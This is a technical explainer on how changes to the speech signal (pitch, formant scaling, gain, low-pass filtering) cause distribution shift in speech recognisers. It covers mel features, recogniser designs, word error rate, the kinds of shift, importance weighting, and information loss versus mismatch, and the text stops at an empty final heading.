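# Distribution shift from changes to the speech signal, and why it degrades speech models at inference time

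## How speech models represent sound and learn from recordings

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. Current recognisers are neural networks that learn the connection between sound and spelling from recordings paired with transcripts, using at least hundreds of hours of speech and often far more. They therefore work best on sound that resembles those recordings. A higher voice, a telephone line or a distant microphone changes the numbers that reach the network without changing the words, and errors tend to rise. Such a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift.

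Following one sentence from speech to text helps show where a change to the signal affects a model. The example here is "please turn the kitchen light off", spoken over two seconds.

### From air pressure to numbers

Speech reaches a microphone as rapid changes in air pressure. The microphone turns these into a voltage, and a converter measures the voltage at regular intervals. The number of measurements per second is the sampling rate. Capturing a wave takes at least two measurements per cycle, one for the rise and one for the dip, so the highest frequency a recording can carry is half its sampling rate (the Nyquist frequency).

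*Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*, a draft chapter of a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), states that most of the information in speech lies below 10,000 Hz, so full accuracy would require at least 20,000 samples a second. Microphone speech is usually sampled at only 16 kHz, which keeps frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. Telephone speech is sampled at 8 kHz because the phone network passes only frequencies below 4,000 Hz. The two sampling rates can't be mixed, so the chapter advises downsampling 16 kHz recordings before using them to build a recogniser for telephone calls. Downsampling removes the upper half of the recordings' frequency range.

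At 16 kHz the two-second sentence is 32,000 numbers. Software cuts them into short overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds, which gives about 200 frames of 400 samples each. Over so short a stretch the sound is roughly steady. A discrete Fourier transform then works out how much of each frequency a frame contains:

$$X[k]=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x[n]\,e^{-j2\pi kn/N}$$

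Here $x[n]$ is the $n$-th of the frame's $N$ samples, and the magnitude of $X[k]$ is the strength of the $k$-th frequency. The values of $X[k]$ form the frame's spectrum. Spectra placed side by side in time order form a spectrogram.

Human hearing separates low frequencies more finely than high ones, and the next step copies this. The mel scale converts a frequency $f$ in hertz into units that listeners judge to be equally far apart:

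$$\text{mel}(f)=1127\,\ln\left(1+\frac{f}{700}\right)$$

By this formula, 1,000 Hz is 1,000 mels, 4,000 Hz is about 2,150 and 8,000 Hz is about 2,840. A bank of 80 filters spaced evenly in mels therefore has about 28 filters below 1,000 Hz and only about 20 between 4,000 and 8,000 Hz. Each filter adds up the energy in its band.

The last step is to take the logarithm of the energy in each band. If the speaker moves closer to the microphone and the signal's amplitude doubles, the energy in every band quadruples and its natural logarithm rises by 1.39, whether the band is loud or faint, so the pattern across bands keeps its shape. A microphone that favours some frequencies multiplies the energy in each band by its own roughly fixed factor, which adds a roughly fixed offset to that band's logarithm in every frame.

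The resulting log-mel spectrogram, a grid of about 200 frames by 80 bands (128 in some newer systems), is the usual input to a speech model. Many systems also rescale it using an average taken over the whole training set, so the input depends on the training recordings even before the network processes it.

Some models use learned filters instead of the fixed mel formula. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, two encoders that learn from untranscribed audio, pass the raw 16 kHz waveform through seven layers of these filters, which produce one vector every 20 milliseconds. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a system for more than 1,600 languages, builds on wav2vec 2.0. Because the filters are learned from the training recordings, replacing the mel formula does not make the model's input less dependent on those recordings.

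### Pitch and formants

The spectrogram of speech depends on two separate things, a source and a filter. *Acoustic Methods for Speech Science* (Kent and Bunta, 2027) sets out this standard account, called source-filter theory. The source is the buzz of the vocal folds or, for a sound like "s", the hiss of air forced through a narrow gap. The filter is the vocal tract, the air-filled tube above the larynx, whose resonances strengthen some frequencies and weaken others.

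The fundamental frequency, or f0, is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, and listeners hear it as pitch. Folds vibrating at 115 Hz also produce harmonics at every multiple of that rate: 230 Hz, 345 Hz, 460 Hz and so on. The resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, appear in the spectrum as broad peaks laid over the harmonics. Moving the tongue and lips shifts these peaks, and the positions of the first two are a major cue to which vowel is being spoken. In Jurafsky and Martin's examples, the vowel of "tea" has its first two formants at 268 and 2,416 Hz. The vowel of "moo" has a similar first formant, at 295 Hz, but a much lower second, at 817 Hz. Formant frequencies for the same vowel also vary between recordings. In another recording in the same chapter, a young woman says "she", which has the same vowel as "tea", with formants at 540 and 2,581 Hz.

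Source and filter can change independently. A speaker can say "see" on a low note or a high one, breathily or not, while the tract keeps its shape. Kent and Bunta treat the two as independent for most purposes, though they note that the two do sometimes interact. On a logarithmic scale the separation becomes a plain sum. In the notation of a University of Illinois lecture,

$$\log|S(f)|=\log|H(f)|+\log|E(f)|$$

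where $S$ is the speech, $H$ the vocal tract and $E$ the source. A log-mel spectrogram contains only the total, and a high f0, whose harmonics lie far apart, traces the formants more coarsely than a low one.

Typical f0 depends heavily on the speaker. Sydney Voice Lab's *Acoustic Analysis Normative Data Reference Sheet* (2025) gives averages in conversation of 115 Hz for men (standard deviation 21) and 199 Hz for women (standard deviation 28), from a study of Australian adults. These figures suggest that the male and female ranges overlap, since two standard deviations above the male mean is 157 Hz and two below the female mean is 143 Hz. *Voice analytics in the wild* quotes ranges that do not overlap, 85 to 155 Hz for men and 165 to 255 Hz for women.

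Children have higher voices still. The Sydney sheet gives averages of 277 Hz for four-year-olds (with individuals from 243 to 329 Hz), 270 Hz for ten-year-olds and 227 Hz for thirteen-year-olds. Its averages for ages 14 to 18 run from 208 to 235 Hz, which looks too high to include many boys whose voices have broken. Each child's speech also varies more than an adult's. *Acoustics of children's speech* (1999), a study of 436 children and 56 adults, found that the variation in f0 and formants within a single speaker may not fall to adult levels until about age 14 or 15.

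Formants, unlike pitch, depend on the length and shape of the vocal tract rather than on the vocal folds. Men's vocal tracts average 16.9 cm and women's 14.1 cm. If the two had the same shape, women's formants would be about 20% higher than men's, but women's f0 is 73% higher in the Sydney averages. Multiplying every frequency in a man's voice by the same factor therefore can't produce a typical woman's voice.

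### From frames to words

Nearly every recogniser starts with an encoder, a stack of network layers that turns the frames into a shorter series of vectors. Each vector represents the sound at one point in the recording and is also influenced by the sound around it. Recognisers differ in how they turn these vectors into text.

The simplest approach adds a single output layer, trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC). At each time step, the layer gives a probability for every letter. Software picks one letter per step and merges repeats, but this alone would turn o-o-f-f-f into "of" even when the speaker said "off". CTC therefore adds a blank symbol to the alphabet. If a blank separates two runs of "f", merging the repeats and then deleting the blanks gives "off". Many sequences can produce the same text, so the text's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those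 sequences. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) emphasize in *Automatic Speech Recognition* that CTC assumes the output at each step is independent of the outputs at all other steps, given the audio. A CTC model therefore doesn't explicitly learn which letters or words follow which, and Jurafsky and Martin consider it essential to add a separate language model.

A transducer removes that assumption. It adds a small prediction network that takes the text produced so far as input, and a third network combines the outputs of the encoder and the prediction network to choose the next symbol. The transducer still processes the audio from left to right, so it can output words while the speaker is talking.

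In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder processes a whole stretch of audio before the decoder writes the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the decoder computes new weights over all of the encoder's vectors, a mechanism called cross-attention. The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the audio and on the tokens before it. Because each token depends on earlier ones, the decoder also learns a language model from its training transcripts, whether or not this is intended. OpenAI's Whisper, probably the best-known encoder-decoder speech model, works on 30-second windows, and its first layers reduce each window from 3,000 frames to 1,500 vectors.

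Speech-input language models use a large language model, already trained on text, as the decoder. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes one example, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. Its encoder takes in 128 mel-type bands per frame and outputs 12.5 vectors a second, so the kitchen sentence becomes 25 vectors. A small network called a projector maps these into the space that the language model uses for words, and the language model generates the transcript. The encoder learned from about 40 million hours of speech, mostly Chinese and English. Such models may not need an encoder at all. In *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026), a language model fed almost directly with mel features got 7.12% of words wrong on average, compared with 6.97% for a similar model with an encoder.

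All four designs are in use. In *Open ASR Leaderboard*, a public comparison of recognisers, Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) counted the open models of each design as of March 2026. The table gives the highest-ranked open model of each design on short English recordings. The error figure is roughly the number of errors per hundred words.

| Output side | Open models | Best-placed example | Average error rate (%) | Seconds of audio processed per second |
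|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 26 | NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 7.40 | 2,730 |
| Transducer | 8 | NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 6.05 | 3,390 |
| Encoder-decoder | 32 | Cohere Labs Transcribe | 5.42 | 525 |
| Language model | 12 | IBM Granite Speech 4.0 1B | 5.52 | 280 |

The models also differ in size and training data, so the differences in the table don't come from design alone. But the pattern in speed is clear enough, and it explains why the older designs are still used.

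### What the recordings fix

People choose a training corpus for its transcripts, licence or size, but it also comes with particular recording conditions, audio formats and speakers. LibriSpeech contains over 1,000 hours of English at 16 kHz, read from out-of-copyright books by volunteers, so the recordings reflect the microphones and rooms those volunteers had. Switchboard contains 240 hours of American telephone conversations from the early 1990s, with nothing above 4,000 Hz. Common Voice, also recorded by volunteers, stores its audio as MP3, so every clip has been through the same kind of lossy compression. The speakers in AISHELL-1, a Mandarin corpus, are mainly from northern China. A speaker's region can matter for pitch as well as accent. Keating and Kuo (2012) cite a comparison of two Mandarin-speaking villages whose overall pitch levels differed by about 30 Hz.

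None of these properties appears in the transcripts, and a model trained on one such corpus has no examples showing that they can vary. If a recogniser is trained only on adults with voices like those in the Sydney figures, the average four-year-old's f0 is 2.8 standard deviations above the mean for the women in its training set, and even further above the mean for the men.

Test sets also reflect incidental choices in how they were made. LibriSpeech's creators ran a recogniser trained on read *Wall Street Journal* text over all the speakers, then used its error rates to split them into an easier part, "clean", and a harder one, "other". "Clean" therefore partly means similar to the speech that recogniser could already handle. Jurafsky and Martin list error rates from around 2023 and 2024 of 1.4% on LibriSpeech clean and 25.5% on CHiME-6, a set of dinner parties recorded with distant microphones.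 The gap is not due to the microphones alone, because people at dinner also speak casually and talk over each other.

Training on more recordings widens the range of sounds a model learns from, even if nobody selects them for variety. Whisper's second version learned from 680,000 hours, most of them English. The 40 million hours used to train Qwen3-ASR have pseudo-labels, which are machine-written transcripts, so the training text is presumably least reliable for recordings that were hard for earlier recognisers.

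### Counting errors

The standard measure of a transcript is the word error rate (WER). Software aligns the transcript with a correct reference so as to need the fewest edits, then counts the substituted words ($S$), deleted words ($D$) and inserted words ($I$) and divides by the number of words in the reference ($N$):

$$\text{WER}=100\times\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

If the recogniser transcribes "please turn the kitchen light off" as "please turn on the chicken light", it has inserted "on", substituted "chicken" for "kitchen" and deleted "off". Three errors in six reference words give a WER of 50%.

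The reference length limits deletions and substitutions but not insertions, so WER can exceed 100%. If the reference has six words, a recogniser that outputs nothing makes six deletions and scores 100%. One that outputs the nine words "thanks for watching and see you again next week", all of them wrong, makes six substitutions and three insertions and scores 150%. A few transcripts like the second can outweigh many good ones in an average over many recordings.

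WER also weights every word equally. If a speaker says "please turn the kitchen light off", a transcript that changes "off" to "on" has one error in six words, a WER of 16.7%. A transcript that changes "the" to "a" has the same WER, but only the first error would leave the light on. Formatting differences should not count as errors, so evaluators usually remove them before scoring. Srivastav and colleagues remove punctuation, capitals and fillers such as "um", and standardise spelling and numbers.

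Character error rate (CER) is the same calculation on characters. If the recogniser writes "lights" for "light", the WER is again 16.7%, but the CER is one error in 33 characters (counting spaces), or 3%. Researchers use CER for languages such as Mandarin, which is written without spaces between words.

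## Which kind of distribution shift a change to the signal causes

Let $x$ be a recording and $y$ its transcript. A training corpus is a sample from a joint distribution $p_{\text{train}}(x,y)$, which gives the probability of each combination of sound and text. The recordings that a recogniser receives later, with their transcripts, come from a joint distribution $p_{\text{use}}(x,y)$. A distribution shift is any difference between the two distributions. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) recommends this definition under the name "dataset shift".

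In speech, $x$ and $y$ are whole sequences. The kitchen sentence has about 200 frames of sound and six words. *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) applies the standard definitions to input and output sequences of unequal length, so these definitions don't require one label per frame.

### Covariate, label and conditional shift

The joint distribution factors in two ways:

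$$p(x,y)=p(y\mid x)\,p(x)=p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often each sound occurs, and $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability of each transcript given the sound. In the other factoring, $p(y)$ is how often each text occurs and $p(x\mid y)$ describes how that text sounds when people say it.

Covariate shift means that $p(x)$ changes while $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same (in statistics, a covariate is an input variable). The term comes from Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Suppose a company trains a recogniser on recordings in which 80% of the speakers are men, but half its customers are women. High voices are more common among the customers than in the training data, but the correct transcript of a given recording is the same.

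Label shift means that $p(y)$ changes while $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same. This happens, for example, when a recogniser trained on cooking podcasts is used to control household lights. Suppose a mumbled word fits "kitchen" twice as well as "chicken". In the podcasts, "chicken" is four times as common as "kitchen", so the odds favour "chicken" by 2 to 1. In the household, "kitchen" is four times as common as "chicken", so the odds favour "kitchen" by 8 to 1. The probability of "kitchen" given this sound rises from 33% to 89%, although each word still sounds the same. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Amos Storkey explains that the remedy is to keep the learned $p(x\mid y)$ and replace the old word frequencies with the new ones. If the new frequencies are unknown, the unlabelled recordings give some evidence about them.

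Conditional shift means that $p(y\mid x)$ changes, and in its pure form $p(x)$ stays the same. If a client decides that "gonna" must now be transcribed as "going to", the recordings don't change, but some of the old transcripts become wrong. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) gives a medical example, in which doctors begin to count further outcomes as "complications". It also points out that adapting to conditional shift takes labelled examples from the new setting, whereas covariate and label shift can be corrected with less. It therefore matters in practice which kind of shift a new microphone causes, because adapting a recogniser with untranscribed recordings requires an assumption about $p(y\mid x)$.

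A signal-level transformation does not change the transcripts, so $p(y)$ stays the same, which rules out pure label shift. In practice, a new channel often comes with different text, since people on the telephone talk about different things from audiobook narrators.

### The usual answer

Speech researchers tend to classify signal changes as covariate shift. *Advancing Test-Time Adaptation in Wild Acoustic Test Settings* (2023) describes this as typical for changes of speaker, background noise and pronunciation, because they are variations in the input. Changes of subject matter count as label shift, and real recordings often combine several of these changes.

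But a change in the input is a covariate shift only if $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same, and someone has to show that it does. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model that detects COVID-19 from coughs, where the training recordings come from silent rooms and later recordings have background noise. This is a covariate shift only if a noisy cough implies the same probability of infection as it would have in the training data, which is not obvious if the noise covers part of the cough.

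Inconsistent terminology makes the question easy to miss. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected contradictory definitions of covariate shift, including one under which $p(y\mid x)$ *does* change. *Listen, Adapt, Better WER* (2022), on adapting speech recognisers, applies the term to any difference between training and test data. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, uses "conditional shift" in a second sense, to mean that $p(x\mid y)$ changes while the class proportions stay fixed.

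Measuring the change in the input also doesn't show which kind of shift occurred. *E-BATS* (2025), another paper on adapting speech models, compares clean and noisy speech by the mean and covariance of the vectors inside the network. For Gaussian noise, the mean contributed 0.031 to the distance and the covariance contributed 0.004. The calculation doesn't use transcripts, so these figures would be the same whether or not the noise had changed the correct transcripts.

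### Choosing recordings and altering them

Selecting recordings by their sound alone, without altering them, guarantees covariate shift. *TAFFY* creates artificial shifts in tabular data this way, by picking a random point among the possible inputs and giving more weight to rows near it. The selection doesn't use labels, so $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same for every input that has positive probability under the new distribution. A speech team could do the same by measuring f0 and keeping more of the high-pitched recordings.

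The company with too few women in its corpus is a slightly different case, because it has the wrong mixture of speakers rather than of sounds. Storkey calls a change in the proportions of several sources "mixture component shift". With $s$ for the source,

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_s P(s\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,s)$$

If the source $s$ can be identified from the recording $x$, $P(s\mid x)$ is 0 or 1, so changing the proportions of the sources doesn't affect $p(y\mid x)$ and causes only a covariate shift. If a recording could be of either a man or a woman, and the likely transcript differs between them, changing the proportions of men and women also changes $p(y\mid x)$ slightly.

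Altering recordings is another matter. Let $T$ be the transformation, so that a sound that would have been $X$ arrives as $T(X)$ with the same transcript. Then the probability of a transcript given the altered sound $x'$ is

$$p_{\text{use}}(y\mid x')=P\big(Y=y\mid T(X)=x'\big)$$

If $T$ is invertible, only one original could have produced $x'$, and the expression becomes

$$p_{\text{use}}(y\mid x')=p_{\text{train}}\big(y\mid T^{-1}(x')\big)$$

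So the right answer for the altered sound is the old answer for the sound with the alteration undone. Covariate shift would require something else, namely the old answer for the altered sound as it stands, $p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x')$. The two agree only if, for every original $x$,

$$p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)=p_{\text{train}}(y\mid T(x))$$

This means that a transformation causes a covariate shift if, for every altered recording, each possible transcript is as likely as it would be if the same sound had occurred in the unaltered training corpus. If the corpus could not have contained such a sound, the right-hand side is undefined, and calling the change a covariate shift is neither true nor false.

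Storkey treats changes of this sort separately, as "domain shift", meaning a change in how something is measured. His examples are mostly photographic, such as a camera company that wants to sell its pattern-recognition software for use on other cameras, or a single camera that moves from good light to bad. Storkey assumes an underlying scene $x_0$ that determines $y$, and a camera that records only $x=f(x_0)$. When $f$ changes, the relation between $y$ and the picture changes, even though the relation between $y$ and the scene stays the same. In speech, the microphone plays roughly the role of $f$, and the voice that of the scene.

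Moreno-Torres and colleagues are stricter still, and use the term covariate shift only when the input causes the label, as when a cardholder's behaviour determines whether a transaction is fraud. When the label causes the input, as when a disease causes symptoms, they call a change in $p(x\mid y)$ with fixed $p(y)$ a concept shift. Speech seems to fit the second case, since the words a speaker chooses shape the sound. Any change of microphone or volume would then be a concept shift.

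That rule is awkward to apply to speech corpora. LibriSpeech's speakers read existing text aloud, but Switchboard's transcribers worked from recordings, and software generated Qwen3-ASR's pseudo-labels from recordings too. The equation above can be applied without deciding whether the text causes the audio or the audio causes the text.

One illustration of covariate shift in Moreno-Torres and colleagues' paper actually shows a conditional shift, because $p(y\mid x)$ changes. The illustration has two classes, whose inputs follow bell curves centred on −1.5 and 1.5. In use, the second curve moves to 0.5, and the best dividing line moves with it. If the classes are equally common, the line goes from 0 to −0.5. An input of −0.25 then most likely belongs to the first class in training and to the second in use. If $p(y\mid x)$ had stayed the same, the best line could not have moved. The same kind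 of shift can happen to a vowel.

### Gain, formants and a low-pass filter

Doubling the amplitude of a recording is invertible as long as the loudest peaks stay within the range the file format can store. It adds 1.39 to every band of the log-mel spectrogram. A recording of "light" at twice the amplitude would still have been transcribed as "light" in the training corpus, so this is a covariate shift.

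Strictly, this holds only if loudness gives no evidence about the words once the rest of the sound is known, though for most purposes the exception doesn't matter. If all the loud recordings in a corpus come from one cooking show, a loud mumble is more likely to be "chicken" than a quiet one is, and doubling the volume shifts the odds slightly.

Formants can't be changed as much without causing problems. *Nominal male vowel speech sounds and first three formant frequencies* lists average formant frequencies for men, based on measurements that Peterson and Barney published in 1952. The first and last rows below come from that table, and the middle row is the first multiplied by 1.28.

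| Vowel | First formant (Hz) | Second formant (Hz) | Third formant (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "aw", as in "bought" | 570 | 840 | 2,410 |
| The same "aw" with formants scaled by 1.28 | 730 | 1,075 | 3,085 |
| "ah", as in "father" | 730 | 1,090 | 2,440 |

For a model whose only inputs are the first two formants, the scaling causes a conditional shift, meaning that the correct output for the same input changes. In the training data, a vowel at 730 and 1,075 Hz is an "ah", but after the scaling, a vowel at those frequencies is an "aw". This happens even though the scaling is invertible and doesn't change the words spoken.

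The distribution of inputs changes as well. The average man's "ah" moves to 934 and 1,395 Hz, which puts its first formant above any in the table. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases where $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$ both change, because they consider them rare and currently impossible to solve. Kouw and Loog also think learning will often be impossible in such cases, except when the domains are related in some exploitable way. The first view seems too pessimistic for speech, since the domains here are related by a single factor, 1.28.

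The third formant can distinguish the scaled "aw" from a man's "ah", because at 3,085 Hz it is far above the 2,440 Hz of the "ah". Shortening a vocal tract by a factor of 1.28 without changing its shape would raise all its formants by that factor. A man's average vocal tract of 16.9 cm would become 13.2 cm long, somewhat shorter than the average woman's 14.1 cm. A model trained on many speakers with short vocal tracts could therefore have learned that these three formants together go with "aw", and for that model the scaling is close to a covariate shift. If the training corpus contains only men with average vocal tracts, it has no vowel with these formants, and $p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x')$ is undefined.

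The kind of shift therefore depends on what happened to the sound, what the model receives as $x$, and who is in the corpus. The figure of 1.28 should also be treated with caution, because *Acoustic characteristics of American English vowels* repeated Peterson and Barney's study with 45 men, 48 women and 46 children, and found numerous differences in the average formants and in how far neighbouring vowels overlap. Listeners in both studies still identified nearly all the vowels, which suggests that they used more information than two formants measured at one moment.

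A low-pass filter, which removes everything above some frequency, differs from both of these changes because it has no inverse. Many originals can lead to the same filtered sound. The new conditional is then an average over all of them:

$$p_{\text{use}}(y\mid x')=\mathbb{E}\big[\,p_{\text{train}}(y\mid X)\,\big|\,T(X)=x'\,\big]$$

An "s" has much of its energy above 4,000 Hz, where an "f" is weak. Suppose, as an idealised case, that a filter removes everything that separates "seat" from "feet", and that 60% of recordings of the two words are "seat". With the full spectrum, the right word has a probability near 100%. After filtering, each recording has a 60% chance of being "seat" and a 40% chance of being "feet". However much it is trained, a model can do no better than to write "seat" every time and be wrong in 40% of cases.

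Whether this is also a conditional shift depends on the training data. In full-spectrum recordings, a weak hissing sound with little energy above 4,000 Hz is nearly always an "f". In filtered recordings it is an "f" only 40% of the time, so $p(y\mid x)$ changes greatly for these ambiguous sounds. But if the training corpus already contains recordings made through the same filter, and their empty upper spectrum identifies them, then the training conditional already gives "f" a probability of 40% for those sounds, and receiving more of them is a covariate shift. The filter removes the same information in both cases, so information loss can occur without conditional shift, although the two often occur together.

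Adding an input flag that marks filtered recordings would remove the conflict, because the same hiss with and without the flag would be two different inputs. The flag wouldn't help a model trained without filtered speech, because its training data would have no examples with the flag. The conditional shift would become a gap in the support of the training data.

### The same pitch shift in other tasks

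Raising the pitch of a recording by 73%, with the formants left in place, takes the average man's 115 Hz to the average woman's 199 Hz. If the corpus contains both kinds of voice, an English transcript should be about equally likely before and after, and the change is close to a covariate shift. (A high f0 does trace the formants more coarsely, so some evidence about the vowels may go.)

In speaker verification, the system decides whether two recordings come from the same person. Suppose they do, but one has gone through a pitch shifter. The correct answer is still "same speaker", but in the training data, two recordings with such different voices would nearly always have come from two people. The correct answer for this kind of input has therefore changed from "different" to "same", so the distribution shift is conditional for this task, even where it is harmless for recognising words.

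In emotion recognition, altering a recording may change its correct label $y$, depending on what $y$ means. If $y$ is the emotion listeners hear in the voice, raising the pitch might make a calm sentence sound excited, and the original label would then be wrong. Processing the recording can't change $y$ if it is what the speaker felt. Researchers need to know which of the two their labels describe before reusing them for altered recordings.

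A large change in the input is therefore not necessarily harmful. *Beyond Invariance* (2026) splits what a multimodal model learns into separate factors and measures how far each one moves when the speakers change. The factor that moved most may encode how individual speakers behave and express themselves. A second factor also moved a good deal, and two others moved comparatively little. The size of a shift doesn't show whether a factor helps predict the label, so the method also uses the effect of intervening on the factor and how stable the factor is across settings.

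### Weighting the training recordings

If a change really is a covariate shift, there is a classical correction for it, called importance weighting. Let $h$ be the model and let the loss $\ell(h(x),y)$ measure how bad its output is for one recording. The quantity of interest is the risk, the expected loss in use. Multiplying and dividing by $p_{\text{train}}(x,y)$ turns it into an expectation over the training distribution:

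$$R_{\text{use}}(h)=\sum_y\int \ell(h(x),y)\,\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x,y)}{p_{\text{train}}(x,y)}\,p_{\text{train}}(x,y)\,dx$$

Splitting each joint distribution into $p(y\mid x)\,p(x)$ puts the same $p(y\mid x)$ above and below the line, because covariate shift means that it hasn't changed. It cancels, which leaves

$$R_{\text{use}}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[w(x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

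Each training recording is weighted by how common its kind of sound is in the new setting compared with the training data. Estimating these weights requires recordings from the new setting, but not transcripts.

Say that telephone-band speech makes up 1% of a training corpus and 50% of the speech in use, and that each kind of speech is otherwise the same in both. Telephone recordings then get a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and the rest get 0.5/0.99 = 0.505. The average weight is 1, as it must be. But a few recordings now dominate, and the weighted average is about as unreliable as one from a much smaller corpus. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, which as a share of the corpus is

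$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w(x)^2]}$$

In this example, the effective sample is a fraction $4q(1-q)$ of the corpus, where $q$ is the share of telephone speech in training. When $q$ is 10%, this is 36%. At 1% it is about 4%, so 1,000 hours are worth about 40. At 0.1% it is 0.4%. At zero, the weight for telephone speech is 0.5/0, which is undefined, because the method needs the training distribution to have support wherever the new one does.

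Weighting may also leave very little usable data even when the training distribution has support at every pitch. Suppose the training speakers are all men whose f0 follows a normal curve with the Sydney averages, a mean of 115 Hz and a standard deviation of 21 Hz, and the voices in use have the same spread around a higher mean. A normal curve never reaches zero, so every pitch has some support. If the mean in use is 21 Hz higher, weighting by f0 gives an effective sample size of 37% of the training recordings. This falls to 1.8% if the mean is 42 Hz higher, and to about one recording in nine million if it is 84 Hz higher, which puts it at the women's average.

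A wider spread of inputs can be worse than a higher mean. Kouw and Loog show that for normal distributions with the same mean, the variance of the weights is infinite if the inputs in use have more than twice the variance of the training inputs. Their later survey, *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019), adds that a weighted classifier converges only if the expected squared weight is finite.

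Even where the weights behave well, they may not be needed. Tian (2024) explains why in *Lecture 3*, with an argument that goes back to Shimodaira. Under the standard log loss, the true $p(y\mid x)$ has the lowest expected loss at each $x$, so it also has the lowest average loss however the inputs are distributed. A model flexible enough to represent it will approach it with enough data, weighted or not. Weighting helps when the model is too simple to do this. Storkey's example is a straight line fitted to curved data, where weighting lets the line follow the part of the curve where the model will be used.

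Large speech recognisers are presumably closer to the flexible case, so the amount of relevant speech probably matters more for them than its share of the training data. If telephone speech makes up one per cent of the training data, that is 10 hours in a 1,000-hour corpus but 6,800 hours in a corpus the size of Whisper's, which has 680,000 hours.

Under a conditional shift, the weights can do harm. If all the speakers in the earlier two-formant example are average men, no vowel in use falls near the old "aw" at 570 and 840 Hz after the scaling, so the training recordings of "aw" get weights near zero. The recordings of "ah" keep their weights because many vowels in use now fall at about 730 and 1,090 Hz, but those are all scaled "aw" vowels. The reweighted corpus therefore contains hardly any examples of "aw", and it trains the model to write "ah" for every scaled "aw".

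Nobody could detect the error from untranscribed recordings alone. Kouw and Loog warn that aligning the input distributions of two domains doesn't align their conditional distributions, and that checking whether $p(y\mid x)$ has stayed the same requires labels from the new domain.

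## Why errors rise: mismatch with training and loss of information

A change to the signal can raise a recogniser's error rate by destroying evidence about the words, which hurts every recogniser, or by leaving that evidence intact but in a form the training recordings didn't cover. Further training can make a model familiar with new kinds of sound but can't restore lost evidence, so how much it helps depends on how much of the damage comes from each cause.

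Let $R_p(h)$ be the error rate of model $h$ on speech from distribution $p$, and let $R^*_p$ be the lowest error rate that any model could reach on that speech, known as the Bayes error. The difference, $E_p(h)=R_p(h)-R^*_p$, is the model's excess error. The rise in error between training conditions and use then splits into two terms:

$$R_{\text{use}}(h)-R_{\text{train}}(h)=\underbrace{\big(R^*_{\text{use}}-R^*_{\text{train}}\big)}_{\text{information loss}}+\underbrace{\big(E_{\text{use}}(h)-E_{\text{train}}(h)\big)}_{\text{change in excess error}}$$

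Information loss is the same for every model, because $h$ doesn't appear in its formula. The change in excess error depends on the model, and mismatch is the part of that change that training on the new sound could remove.

The filter that makes "seat" and "feet" sound alike causes both information loss and mismatch. If "seat" is the word in 60% of the recordings, the best possible model always writes "seat" and is wrong in 40% of cases. A model trained on full-spectrum speech has learned to treat a weak hiss as "f", so after filtering it writes "feet" every time and is wrong in 60% of cases. Both models had error rates close to zero before the filter, so 40 points of the trained model's 60-point rise come from information loss and 20 from mismatch.

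Nobody knows the Bayes error, the lowest error any model could reach, for real speech. But researchers can train a second model on the altered speech. If it makes fewer errors on altered speech than the first model does, the difference is error that training could remove. The remaining rise is the gap between the second model's error on altered speech and the first model's error on the original speech. If each model is about equally far from the Bayes error for its own kind of speech, this gap is roughly the increase in error caused by lost information.

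### Changes that destroy nothing

For some changes, theory settles the first term without any experiment. The mutual information $I(Y;X)$ measures how much the sound $X$ reduces uncertainty about the transcript $Y$. By the data-processing inequality, no processing of the sound can increase it:

$$I(Y;T(X))\le I(Y;X)$$

This also holds for random changes such as added noise, as long as the noise is independent of the words. If $T$ is invertible, the original can be computed from the altered sound, so the inequality also holds in reverse and the two sides are equal.

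Altering the sound with $T$ can never lower the Bayes error, because applying $T$ to an original recording and then running a model for altered sound gives a model for original sound with the same error rate. If $T$ is invertible, the Bayes error cannot rise either, because undoing $T$ and then running a model for original sound gives a model for altered sound with the same error rate. The Bayes error therefore stays the same, which *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) proves formally for classification. The information-loss term is then zero, and the whole rise in error comes from the model's excess error.

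Playing a recording backwards is an extreme case of mismatch without any loss of information. An ordinary recogniser would get nearly every backwards word wrong. But reversal can be undone exactly, so a recogniser trained on backwards speech could in principle do as well as an ordinary one does on ordinary speech.

To preserve all the information in speech, a change must be invertible for the sound that the model actually receives. Multiplying every frequency by 1.28 is invertible in theory, but in a 16 kHz recording it pushes everything above 6,250 Hz past the 8,000 Hz limit, where it is lost. Dividing every frequency by 1.28 pushes nothing past the limit, but it brings peaks closer together on the mel scale, so two peaks that fell into separate bands may now fall into one. A pitch or formant change can therefore cause some information loss for a particular front end.

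Losing information from the speech signal doesn't always cause transcription errors. If a filter makes "seat" and "feet" sound identical, the rest of the sentence "please take a seat" still makes "feet" unlikely, so the best transcript is the same as before filtering.

### A limit on the rise in error

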